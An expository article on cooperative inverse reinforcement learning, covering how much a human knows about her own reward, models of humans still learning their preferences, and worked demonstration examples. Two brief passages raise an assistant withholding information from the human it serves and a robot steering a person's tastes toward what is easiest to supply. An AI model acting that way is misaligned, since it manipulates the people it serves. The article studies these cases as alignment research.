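# What the human knows about its own reward in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and how that changes the best demonstration

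## The game, and what it assumes the human knows

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a human and a robot working towards the human's goals ("robot" here covers any artificial agent, including pure software). The model is a game in which both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only she knows what that is at the start, so the robot has to learn it from her behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making an autonomous system act in ways that benefit the people around it. Many researchers now call such models assistance games.

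A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has reason to behave differently than if she were only doing the task, and CIRL makes it possible to calculate how differently. The calculation assumes that she knows her own reward completely, but people are often unsure what they want. Relaxing that assumption requires being exact about what the human in the game knows, and the definition is easy to misread on this point.

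### Rewards, policies and beliefs

Most of the game's parts come from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in artificial intelligence. At each step, an agent takes an action and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The optimal policy has the largest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less.

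Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses planning, which computes behaviour from a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is useful partly because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of a highway driver, who trades off a safe following distance, distance from the kerb, a larger distance from pedestrians, a reasonable speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, without ever assigning weights to them. Abbeel and Ng modelled the reward as a weighted sum of such features, w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state s and w holds the weights. Their algorithm uses demonstrations to find a policy that does nearly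 as well as the driver on the driver's own unknown reward, though it may not recover w.

Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so a careful learner keeps a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the candidates. Let θ, the reward parameter, stand for whatever number or vector picks the human's reward function out of the family of candidates; in the driving case θ would be the weights w. After the robot sees the human take action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives its new belief b′ from its old belief b:

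b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

Here πᴴ(a | s, θ) is the probability that a human with reward parameter θ would take action a in state s. The robot cannot do the calculation without this probability, so any inference from behaviour to reward rests on an assumption about how people with different rewards behave. If that assumption is wrong, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a good demonstration.

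When an agent cannot see part of the state, its decision problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A robot that helps a person without seeing her θ faces such a problem, with θ as the hidden part. In principle the agent has to take account of everything it has seen and done, but Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), restates a classic result that the agent can act optimally using only its belief about the state. POMDPs are still much harder to solve than ordinary Markov decision processes.

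In game theory, a best response is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is fixed. If the human's policy is fixed, the robot's best response is to infer what it can about θ from the human's actions and then do whatever helps most given its belief.

### Doing a task and teaching it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to two flaws in using IRL for value alignment, where a robot watches people, infers their rewards and acts on them. They illustrate both with coffee. The first flaw is that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own. If it watches someone in the morning and infers that she wants coffee, it will want coffee for itself, which doesn't help her. The simple solution is to fix the robot's objective as maximizing the human's reward, so that what it learns about her only makes it better at serving her.

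The other, more fundamental flaw is that IRL assumes the observed behaviour is efficient for the task, and an efficient way to make a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach someone else to make one. Instead of going straight to the machine, a person who wants the robot to fetch coffee tomorrow might explain the steps, show it where she keeps the spare supplies, and demonstrate what to do with a pot that has sat on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making coffee under guidance and get it wrong. All of this takes time and some of it wastes coffee, so it doesn't fit a model in which the human acts efficiently while the robot only watches.

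### The definition

CIRL makes room for teaching by treating the human as a player. Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

and its parts are easiest to grasp beside an actual game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in an environment modelled on the video game Minecraft, where a human builds a house out of blocks and an assistant helps without seeing the plan.

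| Part | Meaning | In the house-building game |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | the blocks on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, the players' positions and inventories |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the human's and the robot's actions | move, place a block, break a block, do nothing |
| T | probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both actions | how the grid changes after both players act |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters | the structures the human might have in mind, more than 10⁴⁰⁰ of them |
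| R | the reward, given the state, both actions and θ | +1 for a correct placement or removal, −1 for a wrong one |
| P₀ | a distribution over starting states and θ | a random choice from a collection of houses |
| γ | the discount factor | how much later rewards count |

The game begins with a draw from P₀, which sets the starting state and θ. Only the human observes θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) and see each other's action. T then gives the next state. The reward counts towards the robot's total, but the robot's policy uses only states and past actions, so the robot cannot infer θ from past rewards.

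Both players know the prior P₀, which is the robot's belief about θ before the human acts. It doesn't describe any uncertainty of the human's, because she has already seen θ. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that because both players share P₀, either can compute the robot's current belief under any particular human policy. The human can therefore follow the robot's belief as it changes and take it into account when choosing her actions. The prior also makes the strong assumption that the human's reward is in Θ. The robot gives no weight to rewards outside Θ, so no demonstration can convey one.

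The definition contains no instruction to teach and no bonus for learning, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward is enough to motivate both. The human's total includes whatever the robot earns later in the game, so an action that yields slightly less reward now can still be worth taking if it moves the robot's belief towards the true θ and the robot then acts better. The robot's total depends on θ, which it cannot see, so it benefits from information about θ, including information it has to ask for. Neither player gains from misleading the other, since they would share the loss. In the related field of optimal teaching, the objective is the learner's progress, whereas a human in CIRL has reason to teach only while doing so increases the shared reward, which it cannot do once the robot has nothing left to do.

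In an expert demonstration, the human maximises her immediate reward as if no robot were learning from it. In an instructive demonstration, she gives up some immediate reward to improve the robot's belief about θ.

### Three assumptions that are easy to run together

"A human knows what she wants" can mean that she knows θ, that she acts optimally as if she were alone, or that she can state the reasons behind her reward. CIRL treats each of these claims differently.

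Knowledge of θ is part of the definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Θ as a set of parameters "only observed by" the human, and they write the two policies like this:

πᴴ : [Aᴴ × Aᴿ × S]* × Θ → Aᴴ

πᴿ : [Aᴴ × Aᴿ × S]* → Aᴿ

The starred brackets stand for the history of play. The human's policy has one input that the robot's lacks, which is θ itself rather than an estimate of θ or a belief about it. The human therefore knows her reward fully, and nothing that happens during the game can teach her more about it.

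IRL assumes that the human acts as if she were alone, and CIRL drops that assumption. Her policy πᴴ can be any function of the history and θ, including one that sacrifices reward to inform the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games she does better with such a policy. Lazarski and Fisac call a human who ignores the robot "solipsistic". They use a small game to show how little knowing θ may help her when the robot assumes she is solipsistic. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The shape she wants needs the next block at the side. The other shape allows the next block at the side or on top, equally well.

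Suppose the robot gives her shape a probability of 1/4 before she moves. She places her block at the side. A perfectly rational solipsistic human would do that with probability 1 if she wanted this shape and with probability 1/2 if she wanted the rival, so the robot's belief in her shape rises to

(1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 0.4

which is still under one half, and the robot completes the rival shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds the side block and completes the rival shape anyway. She knows exactly what she wants, and whenever the robot's initial belief in her shape is below 1/3 she has no move that gets it built. Lazarski and Fisac show that a robot which interprets her action as one chosen partly to inform it escapes the trap. The human's knowledge is the same in both cases, and only the robot's assumption about her behaviour differs.

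CIRL drops the assumption that the human is a solipsistic expert, but she must still be at least as capable, and if anything more so. The optimal policy pair is the best that the two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human observes θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that computing such a pair presumes that one can program both players, which is not feasible with a person.

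The tuple has a set of actions for the human but nothing that represents an ability to give reasons. She can speak only if the modeller includes sentences among her actions, though her policy depends on the complete θ either way. In the house-building game, for example, the human sees the whole plan, so she knows θ down to the last block. She has no way of stating it, because she can only move, place blocks, break them or wait.

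People who cannot explain their preferences may still have the knowledge that CIRL requires. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. A footnote adds that the reward may be easy to name in English ("personal happiness", for instance) but hard to express as a function of the states that a learning algorithm works with. In CIRL, observing θ means only that the human's actions can depend on it exactly. A driver whose steering and braking reflect her true trade-offs therefore observes θ, even if she cannot describe those trade-offs.

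The formalism omits a practical difficulty. To teach, the human must not only act on θ but also compare what she would do under her own reward with what she would do under rewards she does not have. A skilled driver with no insight into her own trade-offs might give a good expert demonstration but a poor instructive one.

### When the human does not know θ

CIRL assumes that the human fully knows her own reward, and its main computational results depend on that assumption. Finding the best policies for two players who each have private observations is in general far harder than solving a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a CIRL game reduces to a single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, because the human's single observation of θ is the only private information in the game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik,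 Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) also uses the human's full information, to solve that POMDP faster. Neither result, as it stands, covers a human who learns about her reward as she goes from experiences the robot does not see, because she gains new private information at every step.

Researchers have mostly kept the assumption that the human knows her own reward. In the 2025 house-building game, only the human knows the reward parameters at the start. In Lazarski and Fisac's July 2026 paper, only the human observes the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated play, and in each round the human has a private state that represents her preferences or objectives. Hadfield-Menell's thesis presents CIRL as a model of assistance for a "fully informed, strategic, principal" and uses a separate model for a human who does not yet know which option is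 best. In that model, from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the human learns how rewarding each option is by trying it.

The difference affects what a human should demonstrate. Suppose the coffee drinker has bought a new machine and has never tasted espresso. If she makes one to find out whether she likes it, a robot that assumes she observes θ, and so knows her own taste, will count the cup as evidence that she likes espresso. Since she is unsure what she wants, she could make both kinds while the robot watches, put off the demonstration until she has tried them, or show only the parts she is sure about, such as where the cups go.

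## Choosing a model of what the human knows

The robot's designer has to decide what the coffee drinker knows about her own taste before the robot can learn from her cups. This decision determines the inputs to the human's policy πᴴ, and therefore what the robot must keep a belief about. The table lists five options. In all of them, her policy also uses the history of states and actions, as in the standard game.

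| The human | Further input to her policy | What the robot needs a belief about | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | θ | θ | A commuter on a road she has driven for years |
| Has a fixed estimate | One noisy signal about θ, received before the game | The signal, and θ through it | Someone choosing a sofa online, who cannot sit on it until it arrives |
| Still learning | A prior over θ, and each reward as she receives it | θ, and her current belief about θ | Someone in her first week with an espresso machine |
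| Aware of only some features | The parts of θ that concern features she has thought of | θ, and which features she has thought of | Someone arranging a desk who has never considered posture |
| Has no settled θ | How the choice looks to her: the options on show, their order, the wording | How the presentation changes her choices | Someone whose favourite wallpaper depends on which samples lie beside it |

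A human with a fixed estimate of θ is hardly more difficult to handle than a fully informed one. Her estimate is based on a signal x. Neither player will see any further evidence about θ, so both can replace the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) with its average given x. The result is an ordinary CIRL game with x in place of θ. But even a robot that infers x perfectly can still be wrong about θ, because x was the only evidence the human had.

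A human who is still learning her own reward gets evidence about it from her choices, so she has a reason to experiment. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) models a person who learns how much she likes an object by consuming it. She may pick an object that looks slightly worse than her current favourite, because what she learns can improve her later choices.

Someone who has overlooked a feature has no such reason to experiment. Suppose a desk layout's value to her is r times its score for reach plus p times its score for posture. Layout A scores 3 for reach and 0 for posture, and layout B scores 2 and 4. If her true weights are r = p = 1, A is worth 3 to her and B is worth 6. But she has never thought about posture, so she picks A. A robot that assumes she observes all of θ will conclude that 3r ≥ 2r + 4p, or p ≤ r/4, and so will give posture at most a quarter of its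 true weight relative to reach. A learning human who was unsure how much posture mattered might have tried B to find out. Chan and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a robot shows someone a desk configuration she "hadn't considered before", though in their formal model the human can choose every option from the start.

If the human has no settled θ, the game's reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is undefined, so the designer must first decide what would count as helping her. The designer could go by the choices she makes after seeing all the samples together, but treating those choices as the standard is a judgement about her interests that no amount of observation can settle.

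Tastes that change through experience are a milder case. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish preference discovery, in which people find a preference they did not know they had, from acquired taste and habit formation. A designer can represent an acquired taste by including the current taste in the state s and using T to describe how it grows. But the robot could then earn more reward by steering her taste towards whatever is easiest to supply, and few people would consider that assistance.

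### Why a learning human is so much harder to model

When the human is fully informed, the only belief the robot needs is one about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game has an optimal policy pair that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The proof introduces a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that" and gives the robot an action. Since θ is the human's only private information, the coordinator needs to track only the state and a belief about θ.

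For a human who is still learning, the rule would have to choose an action based on all the human's experiences so far, and that list grows with every reward. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) defines a game in which neither player observes θ and only the human sees the rewards. Chan points out that the CIRL reduction fails in this game because the robot must maintain a belief about the human's belief.

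A small example shows why a belief about θ is no longer enough. Espresso either suits the coffee drinker or it doesn't, and at the start both players give each possibility a probability of 1/2. If espresso suits her, any one cup tastes good with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.2. The robot cannot tell from her face how a cup tasted. Now compare two mornings:

- She has never tasted espresso. The robot's belief that it suits her is 1/2.
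- The robot made her an espresso yesterday and she drank it. The robot learned nothing from that, so its belief is still 1/2.

On both mornings she makes an espresso. If she has never tasted one, she has no reason to prefer it to her usual coffee or to avoid it, so the robot's belief should stay at 1/2. If she drank one yesterday and is now choosing by taste, she makes another only if yesterday's was good, so the robot's belief should rise to 0.8. The robot sees the same action and starts from the same belief about θ in both cases, but it should draw different conclusions because she knows different things.

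The robot's best action also depends on what the human knows about her own reward. Someone who has never tasted espresso benefits from being handed a cup, but if she has tasted it, it makes more sense to let her choose and watch what she does. To act well, the robot needs a joint probability distribution over what she likes and what she thinks she likes.

The nesting need not go on forever. In Chan's game the robot has no private observations, so a human who knows how the robot interprets her can work out its belief exactly, without assigning probabilities to what it might think. But even one extra layer can take a lot of computation. Without the special structure of CIRL, the problem is a decentralized POMDP, in which players with separate observations share one reward. General algorithms for that problem take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially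 with the size of the problem.

Chan addresses this by limiting the human's memory. If the human can be in only |Φ| memory states, the game reduces to a single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| · |Φ| hidden states, compared with |S| · |Θ| in CIRL. Without a limit, Φ may need a separate state for every history of the two players' actions. With two actions each and ten steps, that is 4¹⁰ histories, or just over a million. Chan argues, plausibly, that real people remember far less, but the designer then has to specify what they remember and how they update it. An error in that part of the model can mislead the robot as badly as an error about θ.

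CIRL is the special case of this larger game in which the first reward signal the human receives fully reveals θ. A designer who models the human as fully informed therefore assumes that the human finished learning about her reward before she began interacting with the robot.

### Ignorance of the world is a different problem

People are also unsure about facts, such as whether a shop is open or what is in a jar. Models of this uncertainty can look like models of a human who doesn't know θ, so a designer who borrows one should check whether the human in it is uncertain about facts or about θ. In economics, *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) similarly distinguishes "value learning", about one's own tastes, from "institutional learning", about objective circumstances. If the coffee drinker buys decaffeinated beans by mistake, the robot can read the label and tell her,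 but it can't look up whether she likes espresso when she doesn't know herself.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study players who cannot see the whole state of the world. They add to the CIRL tuple a set of possible observations for each player and a distribution that determines what each one sees. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever interfere with her observations. They define interference as choosing an action that leaves her less informed about the state than another action with the same effects on the world and on immediate reward.

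"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" finds that an assistant would sometimes interfere with what the human observes, for three different reasons. First, the assistant may have private information that it can best communicate through what it lets her see. Second, if she chooses whatever gives the most immediate reward, the assistant can hide something to learn her preferences from her choice. This reason disappears when she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she wants. Third, if she makes random errors, and would make more of them with complete information, withholding some of it can make her decision easier. When the human plays optimally, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even though individual actions may look like interference.

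These games are as hard in general as decentralized POMDPs because of private information about the world. Emmons and colleagues keep the CIRL assumption that the human observes θ. A modeller could use the same formalism to represent a learning human by including an unknown taste in the world state and letting the human's observations give partial information about it, but Emmons and colleagues don't analyse that use.

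A robot that only watches faces a related problem when the person acts on false beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, study it using a simulated person who walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Her utility function U scores the restaurants, and her belief p(s) about the state of the world may be wrong. She usually chooses the action with the highest expected utility given that belief, but makes some random errors. The algorithm infers U and p(s) together from her path, along with any tendency to give in to temptation.

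In one episode she takes a long way round to the vegetarian café, and the noodle shop is closed. She may have been avoiding a doughnut shop that would have tempted her, or heading for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. If the algorithm supposes that she firmly believed it was open, the path is most plausible when she also likes noodles a lot. The algorithm learns nothing from the path about how much she likes them if it supposes that she did not believe this. Evans and colleagues showed such episodes to human judges, who also explained the paths by temptation and false beliefs instead of random error. In the first experiment, 120 judges who knew the walker was well informed rated temptation explanations highest.

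This model still assumes that the person knows what she likes. The person on the grid may be wrong about the noodle shop's opening hours, but she plans with her actual U and would act on it correctly if someone corrected her facts. A model of someone who doesn't know her reward would have to replace U in her planning with her expectation of U. Her true utility would then affect her path only through the evidence she had already collected about it, so a person who had never eaten noodles would take the same path whether or not she would enjoy them. The technique of inferring beliefs and preferences together carries over, and a robot watching a human who is still learning her own reward needs something like it.

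### What people know about their preferences and their reasons

Which option fits a real person is partly an empirical question. Some of the best-known experiments on self-knowledge concern people's preferences, and others concern the reasons behind those preferences. Together they are often taken to show that people don't know their own minds, but CIRL only requires people to know their preferences, as the driving example in the previous section showed.

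In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a series of small studies of whether people can say what influenced them. In the most famous, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%, yet students almost never cited the pairs when asked to explain their answers. When asked about the pairs specifically, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect.

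These findings are about whether people know the reasons for their choices. The stockings were identical, so there was no correct preference to know, and the question was about quality, not preference. A person could be just as wrong about why she picks her usual coffee and still pick the one she enjoys most, which is all that a fully informed human has to do. The findings matter more to a designer who plans to ask people which features they care about, since a sincere answer may leave out a feature that influences their choices.

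The main criticism of the stocking study is that position may not have caused people's choices. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that people may have compared the stockings one after another from left to right, so the apparent effect of position would only be a by-product of the order of comparison. Someone who denied that position mattered could then have been right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argues that the stocking case tests knowledge of what caused a decision, which is separate from introspection about the deciding itself. The word-pair study avoids the problem with position because the experimenters decided who memorised which pairs. But its effects appear only in group averages, so it cannot identify which student gave a wrong reason.

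In a choice blindness experiment reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the swapped-in face had. On average, participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the choices they had really made.

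The results were similar for tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers who chose between jams or teas noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the alternatives were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed at most half.

Choice blindness bears more directly on preferences than the stocking study does, since people accepted the outcome they had just turned down. But the first choice may still have reflected a real preference that was too weak, or too poorly remembered, for them to notice the swap a few seconds later. Johansson and colleagues say the experiment warrants no conclusion about the mechanism. Johansson told The Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. However, those interviews also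 depend on people's reports about themselves.

If people often miss mistakes, a human's silence is only weak evidence that a robot chose correctly. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it has brought the right jam, and the human says nothing. If people always noticed mistakes, her silence would show that the jam was right. If they notice only 26% of them, silence follows a mistake with probability 0.74, and the robot's belief that it chose correctly should rise only to 1/(1 + 0.74), or about 0.57. Her explanation of why she likes the jam would add little evidence, since people explain the wrong one just as readily.

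Economists have asked more directly whether people know what they like. According to Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, proposed in 1996, people may have stable tastes that they discover only through experience. Delaney and colleagues tested what would follow if he were right by having 646 people play an online game with ten invented fruits and a loaf of bread. Each fruit had a true value between 50 and 80 points, fixed for each player, and bread was always worth 65. Players started with noisy guesses of the fruits' true values, off by up to 25 points in some games and up to 49 in others. Once a player had bought a whole unit of a fruit, the software replaced her guess with the true value. Points were worth real money, and the game lasted 10 or 20 rounds.

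Most players tried most of the fruits and then stopped. Only 15.9% had tried everything by the end of the 10-round game, and 50.2% by the end of the 20-round game. Because they stopped early, about a third of players finished the longer game having tried every fruit whose starting guess was better than bread, but having missed at least one that really was better. The guesses for untried fruits had also become too low on average, by about 15 points in the last round, because players bought the fruits they overrated and corrected those guesses, but never bought the ones they underrated. A robot that assumes people dislike whatever they never choose will learn the same low estimates.

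Delaney and colleagues assume that people must learn their preferences, and they assign the values in the game themselves. Their experiment therefore measures what happens when people don't know their tastes, but doesn't test whether people know their real ones. A single purchase in the game also reveals a good's exact value, which a single cup of real coffee rarely does. Players didn't always use what they knew. In 21% of choices, they bought a familiar good when a better familiar one was available, though the difference in value was usually small.

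Contrary to Plott's hypothesis, many psychological models have no stable preference to discover. Some economists also suspect that people in repeated markets adjust their valuations towards the prices they see. Settled choices would look the same whether people had discovered their preferences or adjusted to prices.

Research on how well people predict their own enjoyment gives the designer somewhat firmer guidance. Delaney and colleagues cite evidence that people predict fairly well how much they will like something familiar and immediate, but also extensive evidence that people make systematic errors when forecasting their happiness. Modeling a person as fully informed is therefore a reasonable approximation for her usual breakfast, but a poor one for her first week with a new machine. The designer may need different models of the same person for different parts of θ. In the fruit game,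 for example, each player knew the exact value of what she had tasted and had only a fixed estimate of everything else.

### Signs that point to one option

Choices that drift with experience suggest that the human is still learning her reward. Chan and colleagues note that such a human's choices are not independent draws from one distribution, because the distribution shifts as she learns. The choices of a fully informed human who makes random errors also vary, but her late errors should look like her early ones. Before attributing drift to what the human has learned about her tastes, the designer should check whether she has learned something about the world instead. For example, someone who stops walking to the noodle shop may have found out that it closed.

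Learning humans also tend to sample early. In the 20-round fruit game, players discovered the true value of about one fruit per round in rounds 2 to 6, but fewer than one fruit per ten rounds in rounds 15 to 18. After the first five rounds, reversals (buying more of A than B, then later more of B than A) became rarer as the game went on. People can sample when choices are cheap and repeatable, but somebody buying a house may have to act on a fixed estimate.

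The absence of these signs proves much less. In the 20-round game, 86% of players tried nothing new in the last three rounds, whether or not they had found the best fruits. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig conclude that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily on true preferences. A robot that sees steady choices could be watching a fully informed human, one with a fixed estimate, or one who has given up experimenting. The robot can learn more by giving her something she has never picked, without her giving anything up for it, and seeing whether her later choices change, since a fully informed human has nothing to learn from trying it.

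Changes that follow a mere example have a different explanation. Suppose the desk owner says she cares about tidiness and reach, then adds posture after seeing a photograph of someone hunched over a low screen. The photograph gave her no reward, so she cannot have learned from experience how much posture is worth to her. More likely, she had not thought of it. If posture stays on her list when the designer asks again a week later, with other photographs in another order, she had probably been unaware of a feature that matters to her. If her list changes with every new set of photographs and changes back when she sees the old set again, the designer should doubt that there is a settled θ to find.

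## Computing the best demonstration when the human knows the reward

A human who observes θ can calculate how much reward she gives up by giving a demonstration and how much reward it adds to the robot's later work. The best demonstration has the largest net gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a game about office supplies that is small enough to solve by hand.

### Paperclips and staples

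Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She moves first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Before she moves, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

If the mean of the robot's belief about θ is m, the robot expects a reward of 90(1 − m) from making staples, 50 from making 50 of each and 90m from making paperclips. It therefore makes staples when m is below 4/9, 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, and paperclips when m is above 5/9.

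A human who gives an expert demonstration considers only her own two items. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if θ is above 1/2. Making one of each is as good as the alternatives only when θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects an expert demonstration responds as follows:

| She makes | Robot's conclusion about θ | Mean | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
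| Two staples | Between 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | Exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | Between 1/2 and 1 | 3/4 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Now suppose she chooses by the last column. When θ is below 1/2, she compares 92(1 − θ) with 51. The two are equal when 1 − θ = 51/92, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is to make one of each when θ is between these thresholds.

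At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the instructive choice earns her 0.02 less. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so she gains 4.1 later.

The robot has no reason to change its behaviour once it knows that she uses these thresholds. If she makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still its best response. If she makes one of each, the mean is still 1/2. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair as the optimal equilibrium of the game.

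Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns about 69.27, compared with 69.00 when she gives expert demonstrations. The gain is small because she changes her choice for only 11% of the possible values of θ, and never gains more than 5 by doing so. It also couldn't have been much larger, since the pair would earn only 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start and she made whatever she liked best.

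If she makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, she teaches too much, and the average falls to 68.11, lower than if she did not teach at all. At θ = 0.4, for example, the robot responds by making 50 of each, but 90 staples would be worth more to her. With the better thresholds, she makes two staples at θ = 0.4. The robot then estimates θ at about 0.22, which is too low, but it still makes the 90 staples she prefers.

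### When expert demonstration falls short

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove two theorems about games of this kind, in which the robot first learns from the human and then acts alone. They call these phases learning and deployment.

By the first theorem, the robot should act during deployment as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. It will get no more evidence, so it should choose the plan with the highest average reward under its belief about θ. Because the reward is linear in θ, that average equals the reward at the mean. A demonstration that makes the robot more certain without changing that mean therefore does not increase the reward it can expect to earn in deployment.

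The second theorem concerns the human. Write πᴱ for expert demonstration and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. In some games,

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

The theorem means that in some games, if the robot responds as well as it can to expert demonstrations, the human can do better by giving a different kind of demonstration. The paperclip game is one such game, which is enough to prove the theorem. If the robot in that game could make only 90 staples or 90 paperclips, an expert demonstration would give it all the information it could use, and the human would have no reason to give a different one.

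The best demonstration also depends on how much work the robot will do. If the robot repeated its choice ten times without learning anything more, the lower threshold would solve 902(1 − θ) = 501, which gives θ ≈ 0.4446. With more repetitions, the threshold approaches 4/9, where a robot that knew θ would switch from making only staples to making both. The human's own two items then hardly affect what she should demonstrate.

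Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn quickly, even if the robot's software assumes expert demonstrations.

### A rule for longer demonstrations

The paperclip game has only three possible demonstrations to compare. Someone steering a robot around a map has far too many, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive an approximate rule for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. The human chooses the trajectory τ with the largest value of

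φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory, such as the number of steps spent near each landmark. The first term, φ(τ) · θ, is the reward she earns while demonstrating. In the second term, φ_θ is the feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from a human whose reward parameter is θ. The squared distance between φ_θ and φ(τ) measures how far her demonstration is from those totals, and η sets the weight on that distance. If η is zero, the rule produces an expert demonstration, and if η is very large, she cares only about what the robot will infer.

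Matching features makes sense because a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning in this setting adopts a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstration. When rewards are linear, two policies with the same expected totals earn the same reward. If the human demonstrates the totals that are typical of her true θ, the robot's policy should do well on her true reward. The ideal penalty would be the robot's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with acting on the true θ. Computing regret for every candidate trajectory takes a lot of computation, so the rule uses squared distance instead.

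Suppose each step at landmark A is worth 1, each step at landmark B is worth 0.8, and the human has ten steps. An expert takes all ten at A and earns 10. Suppose the robot, which allows for errors and varied routes, would expect six steps at A and four at B from a human with this θ. A tour with five steps at A, three at B and two in between earns 7.4, but its squared mismatch is 1² + 1² = 2, compared with 4² + 4² = 32 for the expert demonstration. The rule selects the tour if 7.4 − 2η > 10 − 32η, or η greater than about 0.087.

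Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of each game, a simulated human steered from the middle of a grid while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward depended on how close the robot was to either 3 or 10 fixed points, whose locations both players knew. For each number of points, they sampled 500 sets of reward weights between −1 and 1 and compared an expert demonstration with an instructive one for each set. The robot used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that assumes the human is noisily optimal.

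They measured the results in three ways:

- the robot's regret;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the trajectories that are likely under the robot's estimate of θ and those that are likely under the true θ;
- the distance between the estimated and true rewards across the map.

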